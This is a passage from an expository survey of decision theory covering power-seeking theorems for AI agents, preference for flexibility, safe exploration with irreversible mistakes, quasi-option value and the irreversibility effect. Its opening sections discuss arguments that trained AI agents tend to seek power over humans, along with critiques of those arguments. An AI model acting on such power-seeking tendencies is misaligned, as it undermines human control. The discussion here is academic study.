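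Counting lotteries can still mislead if we do not check that they match. If the agent already knows the wiring, it can choose between two lotteries by looking at the wall, or between four by watching the coin, because it can let the toss decide which lever to pull. But the average optimal value is 2/3 either way, and watching the coin is better for only 17 in 36 goals. The theorem does not show that watching the coin is better here, because no relabelling turns a certain history into a pair of equally likely ones.

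The theorem would count a great many options for a meaningless display that the agent can paint on, because the display offers an enormous number of lotteries over observations, each with a certain outcome. It would count very few for a power station with a single warning light. This ranking is correct for goals about what the agent sees, but it would be a poor guide to agents whose goals concern the world outside the screen.

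### Agents that do not choose optimally

The results so far assume that the agent finds the best available policy. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with a property they call retargetability. They treat a decision-maker as a function that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The decision-maker is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some fixed permutation turns every parameter that makes it favour $A$ into one that makes it favour $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then within each family of parameters that are permutations of one another, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$.

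Pac-Man can meet this condition without choosing the best outcome. If he always chooses the worst outcome, he dies only when the ghost has the lowest value, which happens in two of the six rows. If he chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, he survives with probability at least 0.993 in four rows and 0.007 in the other two. Even a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes left only on 1 is retargetable. A rule that always goes left is not retargetable, because changing its parameter has no effect.

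This definition doesn't require the decision-maker to see the state or keep track of a correct belief. Turner and Tadepalli introduce their work by noting that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents needn't be close to optimal. But applying their theorem requires proving that a given decision-maker is retargetable. The swaps above prove that an optimal agent at the two levers can be redirected from the wall to the diagram, but they don't prove this for an agent that can't read wiring diagrams.

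Turner and Tadepalli care most about applying their results to training, where the parameter is the reward function and the output is a distribution over trained policies. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with deadly traps and rare rewards that was long very hard for AI agents. If a training method never gets an agent out of the first room, changing the reward three rooms away can't redirect the agent to a treasure there. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful methods will be easier to redirect, and so will have stronger tendencies. They present the step from retargetable training to real systems that seek power over humans as speculation.

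Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether such theorems help establish that AI may soon pose an existential risk to humanity. Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it. The 2021 theorem gets from the first to the second by assuming that agents choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli's result answers the objection to that assumption, since it covers many agents that choose badly. But it doesn't establish which parameters real developers will choose, and a result about most permutations is weak evidence about that, because most permutations of a practical objective, such as winning a football match, would reward an arbitrary set of situations that nobody would bother to specify.

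Turner has since sharply criticized his early work. In 2023 he added a note to his argument about observation histories, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals. Training usually uses reward to adjust the network that chooses the actions, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal. His post about the 2022 paper, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, describes optimal policies as "a red herring for alignment". He thinks the newer theorem, unlike the older one, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and the ways they are trained.

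## Gaining information compared with keeping options open

Tarsney's list of proposed instrumental goals has separate entries for information and for keeping one's options open, but the two are easy to confuse. An agent that reads the wiring diagram before pulling a lever has more power, by each of the measures above, than one that doesn't, though it still has the same two levers. Whether it also has more options depends on what we count as an option.

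The diagram adds no options if we count only the physical actions still available, but it adds two if we count strategies, meaning rules that give an action for each thing the agent may learn. Without the diagram, the agent can only choose left or right, while the diagram also lets it pull whichever lever leads to $x$, or whichever leads to $y$. In general, an agent with $m$ actions and $k$ possible signals has $m^k$ strategies.

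Information increases what the agent can achieve only if some strategy that uses it leads to a lottery over $x$ and $y$ that the agent could not otherwise reach. The number of strategies is a poor measure of this, because watching an unrelated coin toss would add just as many.

### A second lever and a way to leave

Suppose someone removes the right-hand lever, so that the agent has to pull the left one. Averaging over goals as before gives four cases:

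| | Wiring unknown | Wiring known |
|---|---|---|
| One lever | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two levers | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Information and flexibility are what economists call complements here, meaning that each is worth more to an agent that has the other. An agent with only one lever gets $y$ whether or not it learns that the lever leads to $y$. An agent with two levers does no better than an agent with one if it doesn't know how they are wired. Knowing the wiring and having the second lever are each worth 1/6 to an agent that has the other, and nothing to an agent that doesn't.

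They aren't always complements. In the one-shot tiger problem, compare an agent that has to open a door with one that may also leave for a payoff of 0:

| | Tiger's position unknown | Tiger's position known |
|---|---|---|
| Must open a door | −45 | 10 |
| May also leave | 0 | 10 |

Being able to leave is a substitute for information, because an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is can leave rather than risk opening the wrong door. Knowing the tiger's position is therefore worth 55 to an agent that has to open a door, but only 10 to one that can leave. Being able to leave is worth 45 to an agent that doesn't know the tiger's position and nothing to one that does.

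Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, studies which changes to a decision problem have which effect, and traces the answer to the agent's optimal value as a function of its belief. Suppose a change raises that value by $D(b)$ at each belief $b$. The value of a signal then changes by

$$\sum_o\Pr(o)\,D(b^o)-D(b).$$

By Jensen's inequality, the change in a signal's value is never negative if $D$ is convex. If $D$ isn't convex, some signal becomes less valuable at some starting belief. With a single lever, optimal value is a straight line in the belief, so adding a second lever always gives a convex $D$. The option to leave adds 45 at even odds and nothing at certainty, so its $D$ is hump-shaped and information becomes less valuable.

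### Uncertainty about future tastes

In the tiger problem, leaving is valuable to an uninformed agent because it is the best thing to do. People also keep options they don't currently expect to use. Kreps (1979) offered an explanation in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered choices among "opportunity sets", or menus, from which a person will later pick one item. The person has a preference for flexibility if she considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.

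Someone who is sure of her tastes meets this condition trivially, because she values a menu exactly as much as its best item. Combining two menus therefore never gives her anything better than the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combination to be strictly better than both.

Suppose a traveller is packing for a train journey and is equally likely to be alert or tired on the day. A novel is worth 10 to her if she is alert and 2 if she is tired, and a magazine is worth 4 if she is alert and 8 if she is tired. Either one alone is worth 6 on average. If she packs both, she can read the novel when alert and the magazine when tired, which is worth 9 on average. She would give up as much as 3 to pack both instead of one, even though she will read only one.

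Kreps proved that a whole class of preferences over menus fits this pattern. In his theorem there are finitely many items, and the person can rank all menus consistently. Two further conditions apply. She has a preference for flexibility, and if adding certain items to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first makes no difference either. She then ranks menus as if the value of a menu $M$ were

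$$W(M)=\sum_s p(s)\max_{a\in M}u_s(a),$$

where each $s$ is a possible future taste, $p(s)$ is its probability and $u_s(a)$ is the worth of item $a$ to someone with that taste. It is easy to see why such a person meets the last condition. If the new items add nothing, none of them beats the best item in the original menu under any taste she might have, and a larger menu is only harder to beat. The difficult part of the proof runs the other way, from the conditions to the formula.

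Like the informed side of Good's theorem, the formula is a sum of maxima, but with tastes in place of signals. If the traveller had to pick a book from her bag before finding out how she felt, packing both would be worth 6, the same as packing one. So her preference for both depends on expecting to learn something before she chooses. The numbers would be the same if she learned a fact about the world, such as whether the carriage was quiet or noisy, instead of whether she was alert or tired.

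In Kreps's model, many different sets of tastes may fit the same ranking of menus, so an observer who sees only the ranking can't recover everything in the formula. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) enriched the set of choices and assumed that each possible future self maximises expected utility, which makes the set of future tastes essentially unique. They also allowed for people who sometimes want a smaller menu, such as someone who would rather not have cake in the house.

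The probabilities are harder to determine. Suppose the traveller's chance of being alert is 1/5 instead of 1/2, and the novel and the magazine are worth 25 and 10 to her when she is alert and 1.25 and 5 when she is tired. Every menu has the same value as before. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind can't separate a person's possible tastes from how likely she thinks each one is. He addresses the problem by letting her ranking of menus depend on objective states, such as the weather, that an observer can also see.

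### How much the agent still expects to learn

If flexibility is valuable because of information still to come, an agent that expects more information should be willing to give up more to stay flexible. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, developed this idea for an agent that takes a position, learns something and may then move to another position at a cost. One position is more flexible than another if the agent can reach a larger set of later positions from it at any given cost. Cash is more flexible than a house because a homeowner has to sell the house before she can buy something else. Jones and Ostroy use the link between flexibility and expected information to explain why people hold money and why they may delay an investment they can't undo.

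The link needs conditions, which the one-shot tiger problem makes visible. Suppose the agent decides in advance which options to keep, hears some free growls and then chooses:

| Information before choosing | Leave only | Doors only | Doors and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −45 | 0 |
| One growl | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Two growls | 0 | −6.5 | 4.975 |
| Three growls | 0 | 3.318 | 5.804 |
| Tiger's position | 0 | 10 | 10 |

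Jones and Ostroy's idea fits an agent deciding whether to commit itself to leaving. Keeping the option to open a door as well is worth nothing if the agent will hear at most one growl. The option's value then rises with each further growl towards 10, which is what it would be worth if the agent could see the tiger. When the alternative is committing to a single action, more information in Blackwell's sense never weakens the case for flexibility, because it can't change that action's expected utility.

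But suppose the agent will keep the doors in any case and is deciding whether to keep the option to leave. That option is worth 45 if the agent will get no information, 6.5 if it will hear one growl, 11.475 with two growls, 2.486 with three, and nothing if it will see the tiger. Keeping the option makes the agent's position more flexible, since it adds an action and removes none, but the option's value mostly falls as the agent expects to learn more.

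Larry Epstein found in 1980 that, in a three-period model, the effect of future information on today's choice depends on whether the value of the problem the agent will face later satisfies a certain condition. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich translate this into a necessary and sufficient condition on the model's basic ingredients and prove that the effect is generically ambiguous. They also identify all the specifications in which the effect is unambiguous, and these include every classical model in the literature they discuss. The apparent tendency for agents to stay flexible when they expect to learn more may therefore be due in good part to which models economists chose to study.

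The table also shows that flexibility in Kreps's sense differs from simply having a good option. Flexibility is useful here to an agent that will learn enough to change its mind but not enough to be sure. The agent does strictly better with both the doors and the exit than with the better of the two only when it hears two or three growls before choosing. With one growl or none, it would leave anyway, and if it could see the tiger, it would always open a door.

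### Looking that uses up an option

A free signal leaves all of the agent's actions available, but many ways of gaining information remove some of them. Suppose the agent can discover the wiring only by dismantling a lever, which ruins that lever. It then knows where the other lever leads, but that is the only one it can pull. Its average utility is 1/2, the same as if it had never looked. It has moved from the bottom left of the four-case table to the top right.

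The test would be worthwhile if the agent had spare levers. If two levers produced $x$, two produced $y$, and the agent knew which levers formed a pair, it could dismantle any one of them, learn the wiring of all four and still get whichever outcome it preferred. A brickmaker similarly crushes a few bricks to find out how strong the rest of the batch is.

Exploration is riskier when the agent doesn't know which actions are destructive. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, avoids this problem by assuming that the world is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) do not make this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

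In a small example of what can go wrong, an agent can pull a safe lever for a reward of 1/2 at each step, or press a red button. Pressing the button fixes the reward at every later step, at 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses. If a designer guarantees that the agent will eventually do as well as possible in the good world, the agent must press the button there sooner or later. Since it can't tell the worlds apart, it will press the button in the bad one too. After that, no action can change its reward, so the agent still meets the guarantee.

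Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about such guarantees. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is one whose value approaches the optimal value, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The optimal value is the best the agent can achieve from wherever it has ended up. The main assumption, called No Heaven, is that in the true environment the agent's value doesn't approach the maximum, which would require near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of limited length would bring it about with at least some minimum probability $\varepsilon$.

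The proof has two steps:

1. The agent tries everything. Suppose it stopped trying some plan. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. In that environment the agent would go on missing them, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal.
2. Repetition does the rest. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding it is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000. With endless attempts it is zero.

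If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left with no recognisable chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated. They defend the word by noting that mental hospitals treat even a pen as giving a person the capacity to destroy herself. They don't apply it to a chess program, but it still seems too strong for some agents, since a robot in a well-built enclosure might be unable to destroy itself but still fully able to do its job.

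It hardly helps to weaken the guarantee so that the agent's shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. The event still either happens or becomes so rarely accessible that the long-run fraction of time in which it is accessible falls to zero. The same is true of the three best-known designs that meet one guarantee or the other, even without the No Heaven assumption. These results don't establish how soon disaster comes, and a cautious design might last a very long time.

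### What Bayes-optimal and supervised agents do instead

The problem is that asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about every computable environment, however improbable the agent finds it. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to find out whether it could fly.

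If an expected-utility maximiser gives the good world probability $g$, pressing the red button is worth $g$ per step on average and the safe lever is worth 1/2, so the agent presses the button only if $g$ exceeds 1/2. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, an idealised agent that is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

In their example, the agent can lose rewards but can't fall into a trap. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth $0.25+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that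 it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up and won't find out if the action starts giving 1 at step 200.

This makes stopping reasonable, but it doesn't make exploration safe. An agent that assigns the good world a probability of 0.9 presses the red button, and it cannot recover if its prior was badly wrong.

Researchers who study safe exploration therefore add other protections. Cohen and colleagues survey methods that penalise risk, copy an expert, ask for help in unfamiliar situations or let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. One method permits only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state. The agent keeps its options open while it learns, but it has to judge which actions are reversible before it has tried them.

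The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn by watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety comes from the mentor, who must be someone who won't do what the designers fear.

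The authors concede that a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions would do better just to veto them. They doubt this will always work, because a person may avoid a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions without realising that it is dangerous.

### Does gaining information count as keeping options open?

If options are available actions, it does not. Free information leaves them as they were, and a test or an experiment may remove some.

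If options are attainable lotteries, free information keeps all of them open and sometimes adds more. Information that uses up an action may not keep them all open. Dismantling one of two levers leaves the agent with the same single lottery it had before, but pressing the red button permanently gives up the steady 1/2.

Gaining information cannot replace keeping options open, or vice versa. Information is worthless to an agent with only one available action. If an agent's goals are settled, keeping two actions available is worth more than having just the better one only if the agent expects to learn something before it has to choose.

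## Quasi-option value: how expected learning changes irreversible choices

An agent that expects to learn something useful has a reason to put off actions it can't undo. Economists first measured the strength of this reason for public decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered whether a planner should develop such land when nobody yet knows what it would be worth undeveloped. The usual cost-benefit method replaced each uncertain benefit with its expected value and approved any project whose benefits exceeded its costs. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method overstates the case for development because it leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting.

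### The valley

Suppose that developing a valley yields 1 now and 6 later. Leaving it wild yields nothing now, but later a wild valley will be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The 10 might come from a plant that turns out to be medically useful. The planner can wait and still develop later for the 6, but can never undo development. These figures already include any discounting, and the planner wants to maximise their expected total.

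Developing now is worth 7. If the planner waits but learns nothing, she will develop later, because 6 is more than the 5 she can expect from a wild valley. Waiting is then worth 6. If she will find out what the wild valley is worth before she has to choose, she will keep it in the good case and develop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.5\times10+0.5\times6=8.$$

A planner who expects to learn should therefore wait, and one who doesn't should develop now. The quasi-option value is the amount learning adds to the value of waiting, which is $8-6=2$. It also equals the one-in-two chance that the wild valley is worth keeping, multiplied by the 4 that the planner would then gain by keeping it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes it in this second way, as the expected loss from cases where someone who had developed would want to undo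 the development.

The planner in this example is risk-neutral. Environmental economists also use "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's aversion to risk. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against confusing the two.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat the quantity as a shadow tax on development. A planner who ignores learning compares 7 with 6 and develops. If she first subtracts a tax of 2 from the value of developing, she compares 5 with 6 and waits. The difference of 1 is also the true advantage of waiting. Development can still be the right choice under the tax. If it yielded 3 now instead of 1, it would be worth 9 in total, or 7 after the tax, and the planner should go ahead even though she could learn more by waiting.

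### Why it can exceed the value of information

The value of information in the whole problem is only 1. The planner's best plan with learning is worth 8, and her best plan without it, which is to develop now, is worth 7.

Suppose a biologist offers to tell the planner next year what the wild valley is worth. If the law forbids development this year, the planner should pay up to 2 for the answer, because she will otherwise get 6. If she is free to develop now, she should pay no more than 1, because she can get 7 without the biologist. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call this kind of option value a conditional value of information, meaning what information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. They suggest measuring it by asking planners how much they would pay for information, assuming they had decided to wait.

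The distinction matters when information has a price. A study priced at 1.5 costs less than the quasi-option value, but the planner shouldn't buy it. If she waited and paid for it, she would end up with 6.5 on average, less than the 7 she gets by developing now.

The quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information, as Hanemann's 1989 paper with Fisher makes clear. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value*, from the same year, describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information. This bound is a lower one, although the wording could suggest an upper one. If the planner would wait with or without learning, the two values are equal. If she would develop now in either case, information is worth nothing to her, but the quasi-option value may still be positive. If learning makes her wait when she would otherwise have developed,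 the quasi-option value is larger by the amount she would lose by waiting without learning. In the valley this is $7-6=1$, the difference between the quasi-option value of 2 and the value of information of 1. Learning can't make her switch from waiting to developing, because it never lowers the value of waiting and doesn't change the value of developing now.

### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats an investment opportunity like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Their option value is the best an investor can do when she can either invest now or wait, learn and then decide, minus the best she can do when she must invest now or never.

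A planner who must decide now or never can develop the valley for 7 or leave it wild forever for an expected 5. Being able to wait and learn raises her best result from 7 to 8, so the Dixit–Pindyck option value is 1. This happens to equal the value of information here, but the two can differ. The table varies what development yields now and leaves everything else unchanged:

| | Yields −1 now | Yields 1 now | Yields 3 now |
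|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Wait and learn | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Quasi-option value | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of information | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, development begins with a loss, as building projects often do. The planner therefore gains 1 from delay even if she learns nothing, because developing later is worth 6, while either choice in the now-or-never problem is worth only 5. Learning adds another 2, which brings the Dixit–Pindyck option value to 3.

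Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, a working paper whose argument also appears in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014), separates these two sources of value. He defines the simple option value as the gain from being able to develop later, without learning, compared with leaving the valley wild forever. In all three columns this is $6-5=1$. The net present value of the project is the value of developing now minus the value of leaving the valley wild forever, or 0, 2 and 4 in the three columns. Traeger proves that the planner should develop now exactly when

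$$\text{net present value} > \text{quasi-option value} + \text{simple option value}.$$

The right-hand side is 3, so only the third project should go ahead immediately. If development yielded 1.5 now, a planner who left out the simple option value would develop immediately, because the net present value would be 2.5, which is more than 2. But waiting would be worth 8 and developing only 7.5. Fisher and Hanemann's tax doesn't need the simple option value as an extra term because it starts from a comparison with waiting, which already includes the option to develop later.

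The Dixit–Pindyck option value gives a simpler rule, which is to wait whenever it is positive. When it is zero, the planner also needs to know the sign of the net present value. For example, the option value is zero in the third column, where she should develop at once. It would also be zero if developing yielded 1 now and the wild valley were certain to be worth more than 7 later, in which case she should never develop.

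Economists have sometimes treated the two option values as the same. Traeger reports that Fisher tried to prove them equivalent in 2000 and that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not. The OECD chapter defines "quasi-option value" differently, as the value of waiting minus the value of the better option between developing now and preserving forever. Under that definition, quasi-option value would be 1 instead of 2 for the original valley, and −1 in the third column.

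### No bonus for a complete calculation

The 8 for waiting already includes the quasi-option value, so adding another 2 would count the same learning twice. In the third column, this mistake would make waiting appear to be worth 10, and the planner would turn down a project worth 9 for an alternative worth 8.

Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis and is not something to estimate separately and add, though they dispute his other claims about it. They add that it is the right correction for an analysis that replaces uncertain benefits with their expected values and ignores learning. The OECD chapter also states that quasi-option value is not a component of total economic value, the sum of the various benefits of a natural site, though the literature often presents it as one.

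The correction can be large enough to matter. In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann consider a tract of mountain land in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a perennial wild relative of corn had been discovered. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the tract at \$3.111 billion and those of preserving it at \$0.763 billion. The quasi-option value is \$0.328 billion. A planner who ignored learning would develop the tract if the present benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by any amount. She should develop it only if the excess was more than \$0.328 billion.

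Empirical estimates of quasi-option value are rare. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

The irreversibility effect is the claim that expected learning favours the choice that keeps more options open. It must hold in the valley, because developing everything leaves nothing to decide, so learning can add value only to waiting. But many choices are less extreme, and deciding how much to build, save or emit usually leaves something to decide later.

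Graham-Tomasi proves that the effect still holds for one such problem. The planner chooses how much land to develop in each of two periods, and the benefits in each period depend in the same way on how much land is developed by then, with diminishing returns. Without learning, she develops the amount that is best for the first period and then stops. Expecting to learn can't give her a reason to develop more than this at the start. Doing so would lower her first-period benefits, and it couldn't raise her later benefits because she could still develop the extra land in the second period.

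The argument works because early development affects later benefits only by limiting the planner's choices. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition that applies more widely. Let $x$ be the amount chosen now and $J(x,b)$ the optimal value of the later problem when the agent holds belief $b$. Write $J_x(x,b)$ for the slope of $J$ in $x$, which measures how much a little more $x$ now would add later. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher state the result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). If $J$ is concave in $x$ and the problem has a single, interior solution, then:

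- if $J_x$ is concave in the belief, an agent that expects a more informative signal chooses the same $x$ or less;
- if $J_x$ is convex in the belief, it chooses the same $x$ or more.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. If $J_x$ is convex in the belief, a more informative signal raises its average or leaves it the same, so a little more $x$ now is worth at least as much as it was with the less informative signal. The choice of $x$ depends on this slope, so the convexity of $J$ itself, which makes free information worth having, is not enough to determine how the choice changes. The condition also doesn't involve irreversibility, so to tell whether the agent is keeping its options open, we have to check separately whether more $x$ gives it more options or fewer.

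#### A saver who keeps fewer options open

Epstein's savings problem shows how the effect can reverse. A woman has 100 to spend over three periods. Her savings from the first period keep their value, while her savings from the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. She may or may not learn which before she decides how much to save in the second period. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open because it leaves her more to divide between the last two.

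Her total utility is the sum of her utilities in the three periods. For two utility functions for consumption $c$, her best first-period savings are:

| Utility in each period | If she won't learn the return | If she will learn the return |
|---|---|---|
| $2\sqrt{c}$ | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| $-1/c$ | 71.1 | 70.3 |

With the square-root utility, she doesn't mind much if one period is leaner than another. She saves more when she expects to learn, so that she has more to invest if the return is high. With the utility $-1/c$, lean periods are much worse for her. Learning lets her divide her savings better between the last two periods, so she needs less for them. When she expects to learn, she therefore spends some of the gain at once and saves less, which reduces her flexibility.

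*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a test that explains the difference. The effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility. Each level of savings is worth what it would be worth without learning, plus the value of information to someone who has saved that much. If the value of information rises with savings, the prospect of learning raises the best level of savings. For the saver with utility $-1/c$, information is worth about $0.42/y$ if she has saved $y$, so its value falls as she saves more.

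Narain and colleagues attribute this reversal to the saver's unwillingness to shift consumption between periods. Risk aversion could also explain it, and the usual utility functions can't separate the two because a single number sets both. Narain and colleagues therefore simulated savers with preferences that allow the two to vary independently. Expecting to learn never led savers to save less if they were willing enough to shift consumption, however risk-averse they were. This supports the economist Charles Kolstad's earlier claim that the irreversibility effect is separate from risk aversion.

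Narain and colleagues consider the reversal a special case and argue that the effect holds widely. That seems reasonable for projects whose benefits are sums of money. But the saver with utility $-1/c$ just dislikes lean years, as many households and governments presumably do.

In another of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price may lead it to buy more machines or fewer, depending on how easily workers can replace machines and on its returns to scale. Epstein took this as a failure of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues defend the effect by defining flexibility as the ability to produce a wide range of output. When workers can easily replace machines, having fewer machines gives the firm a wider range, and otherwise having more machines usually does. By this standard, the firm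 always moves towards flexibility. This is a good reply, but it means that the effect no longer favours holding back, because a firm may keep its options open by making a larger irreversible investment.

### Irreversible action and irreversible delay

Waiting keeps options open in the valley, but waiting to control pollution may close them. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that don't recover when pollution stops. Trout may never return if another species has taken their place. An authority that controls pollution now can allow it again later, but if it delays, it may not be able to bring back the trout.

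They therefore define the correction for ignoring learning more generally, as the value of later information to an authority that has acted minus its value to one that has not. In the valley, the first value was zero because development left nothing to decide. When neither value is zero, the correction can be positive or negative.

Climate policy has irreversibility on both sides, as the OECD chapter points out: money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, and so may the climate that emissions change. Suppose that preventing climate damage costs 4 if a government starts now. If it does nothing, the damage will be 10 or 0 with equal probability, and it will learn which before the next period. The effect of expected learning on the case for starting now depends on what the government can still change afterwards:

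| | Damage still preventable later, for 4 | Damage no longer preventable later |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 spent at the start | −2 | 0 |
| 2 spent at the start and 2 later, unless the government stops | −1 | +1 |

In the top left cell, a government that has already spent the 4 gains nothing from the news. One that has waited would spend 4 later without the news, but with it spends 4 only half the time, saving 2 on average. Learning therefore favours delay by 2. In the bottom right cell, a government that has waited can't use the news, while one that has started can stop if the threat turns out to be nothing, saving 1 on average. Learning in this case strengthens the case for acting at once.

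Physical irreversibility isn't enough to produce such an effect. Suppose a country can safely emit a total of either 6 or 10 units over two periods and will learn which after the first. If it emits 5 units at the start, it can't take them back, but it can still meet either limit by emitting 1 or 5 units later. It might wish to undo some of its emissions only if it emitted more than 6 units at the start. Graham-Tomasi makes the same point about land. If nothing the planner might learn would make her regret her first choice, expecting to learn gives her no reason to change it.

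So the prospect of better climate science doesn't by itself favour delay or early action. Attanasi and Montesano's *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (2010) lists Ulph and Ulph, along with Epstein and Hanemann, among the economists who showed that expected learning need not lead to more preservation.

### Learning by developing a little

Until now the planner has learned about the valley just by waiting, but sometimes only development reveals what the land is worth. Freeman and, independently, Miller and Lad showed in 1984 that this strengthens the case for developing some of it, because a planner who leaves all of it alone learns nothing.

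Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept the result but question how often it applies. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But people usually find out whether a wild plant has medical uses by studying it, which may be expensive but doesn't require building on the plant's habitat.

How much to develop also depends on how quickly development produces information. Suppose the planner can develop any fraction $d$ of the valley, with all benefits in proportion to area. Let $\pi(d)$ be the probability that this reveals what the wild land is worth. Each developed part yields 7, and each part left wild is worth 6 plus 2 times the chance of learning, so the total is

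$$7d+(1-d)\big(6+2\pi(d)\big).$$

Freeman assumed that any development reveals everything. The total is then $8-d$ for any positive $d$, and the planner should develop the smallest plot she can. If that plot is a hundredth of the valley, her plan is worth 7.99. But if the chance of learning equals the fraction developed, she should develop three quarters of the valley, for a total of 7.125. If the chance of learning is $\sqrt d$, so that the first plots add more to it than later ones, she should develop about 59 per cent.

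In all three answers, she develops only part of the valley. She would develop none of it if she could learn everything by waiting, and all of it if she could learn nothing. She leaves part of it wild because she needs land on which to use what she learns.

Attanasi and Montesano study planners who may learn both by waiting and by developing. They define the waiting value as the gain from information that may arrive by itself, if the planner makes her best choice both with and without it. When the information is sure to arrive, the valley's waiting value is 1, equal to the value of information, and they show that the quasi-option value is an upper bound on the waiting value. Their testing value is the further gain from also being able to learn by developing.

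They find that testing can lead a planner to preserve more. Suppose she has a 45 per cent chance of learning the valley's worth just by waiting. Without testing, leaving the valley wild for now is worth $6+0.45\times2=6.9$, so she develops all of it, which is worth 7. If development can also reveal the answer, with an independent probability equal to the fraction developed, she develops only about 55 per cent, for a total of about 7.23.

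Attanasi and Montesano also report the surprising result that the testing value rises with the chance of learning without a test. In the valley, this holds only until that chance reaches one half. The testing value rises from 0.125 if the planner can't learn by waiting to 0.25 if she has an even chance of doing so, because a better chance reduces her loss from leaving part of the valley undeveloped. Above one half, the testing value falls, since she would now wait even if she couldn't test. Once the chance reaches three quarters, a test is no longer worth the land it uses up, and she leaves the whole valley wild until she has to decide.

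## When a single agent should refuse free evidence

Good's theorem makes assumptions about what the agent wants, what it observes and how it will respond. Any of these can fail even if nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. When one does, refusing free evidence is sometimes the agent's best option. In other cases, the evidence wasn't really free, or the agent's decision rule is flawed.

### When knowing changes the outcome

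Good's theorem assumes that utility depends on outcomes and not on the agent's beliefs. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She likes the novel for its suspense, but she can first read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 4 spoiled, and the biography is worth 7. Reading the summary would make her switch from the novel to the biography and get 7 instead of 10, so she should refuse it even if reading it takes no time or money.

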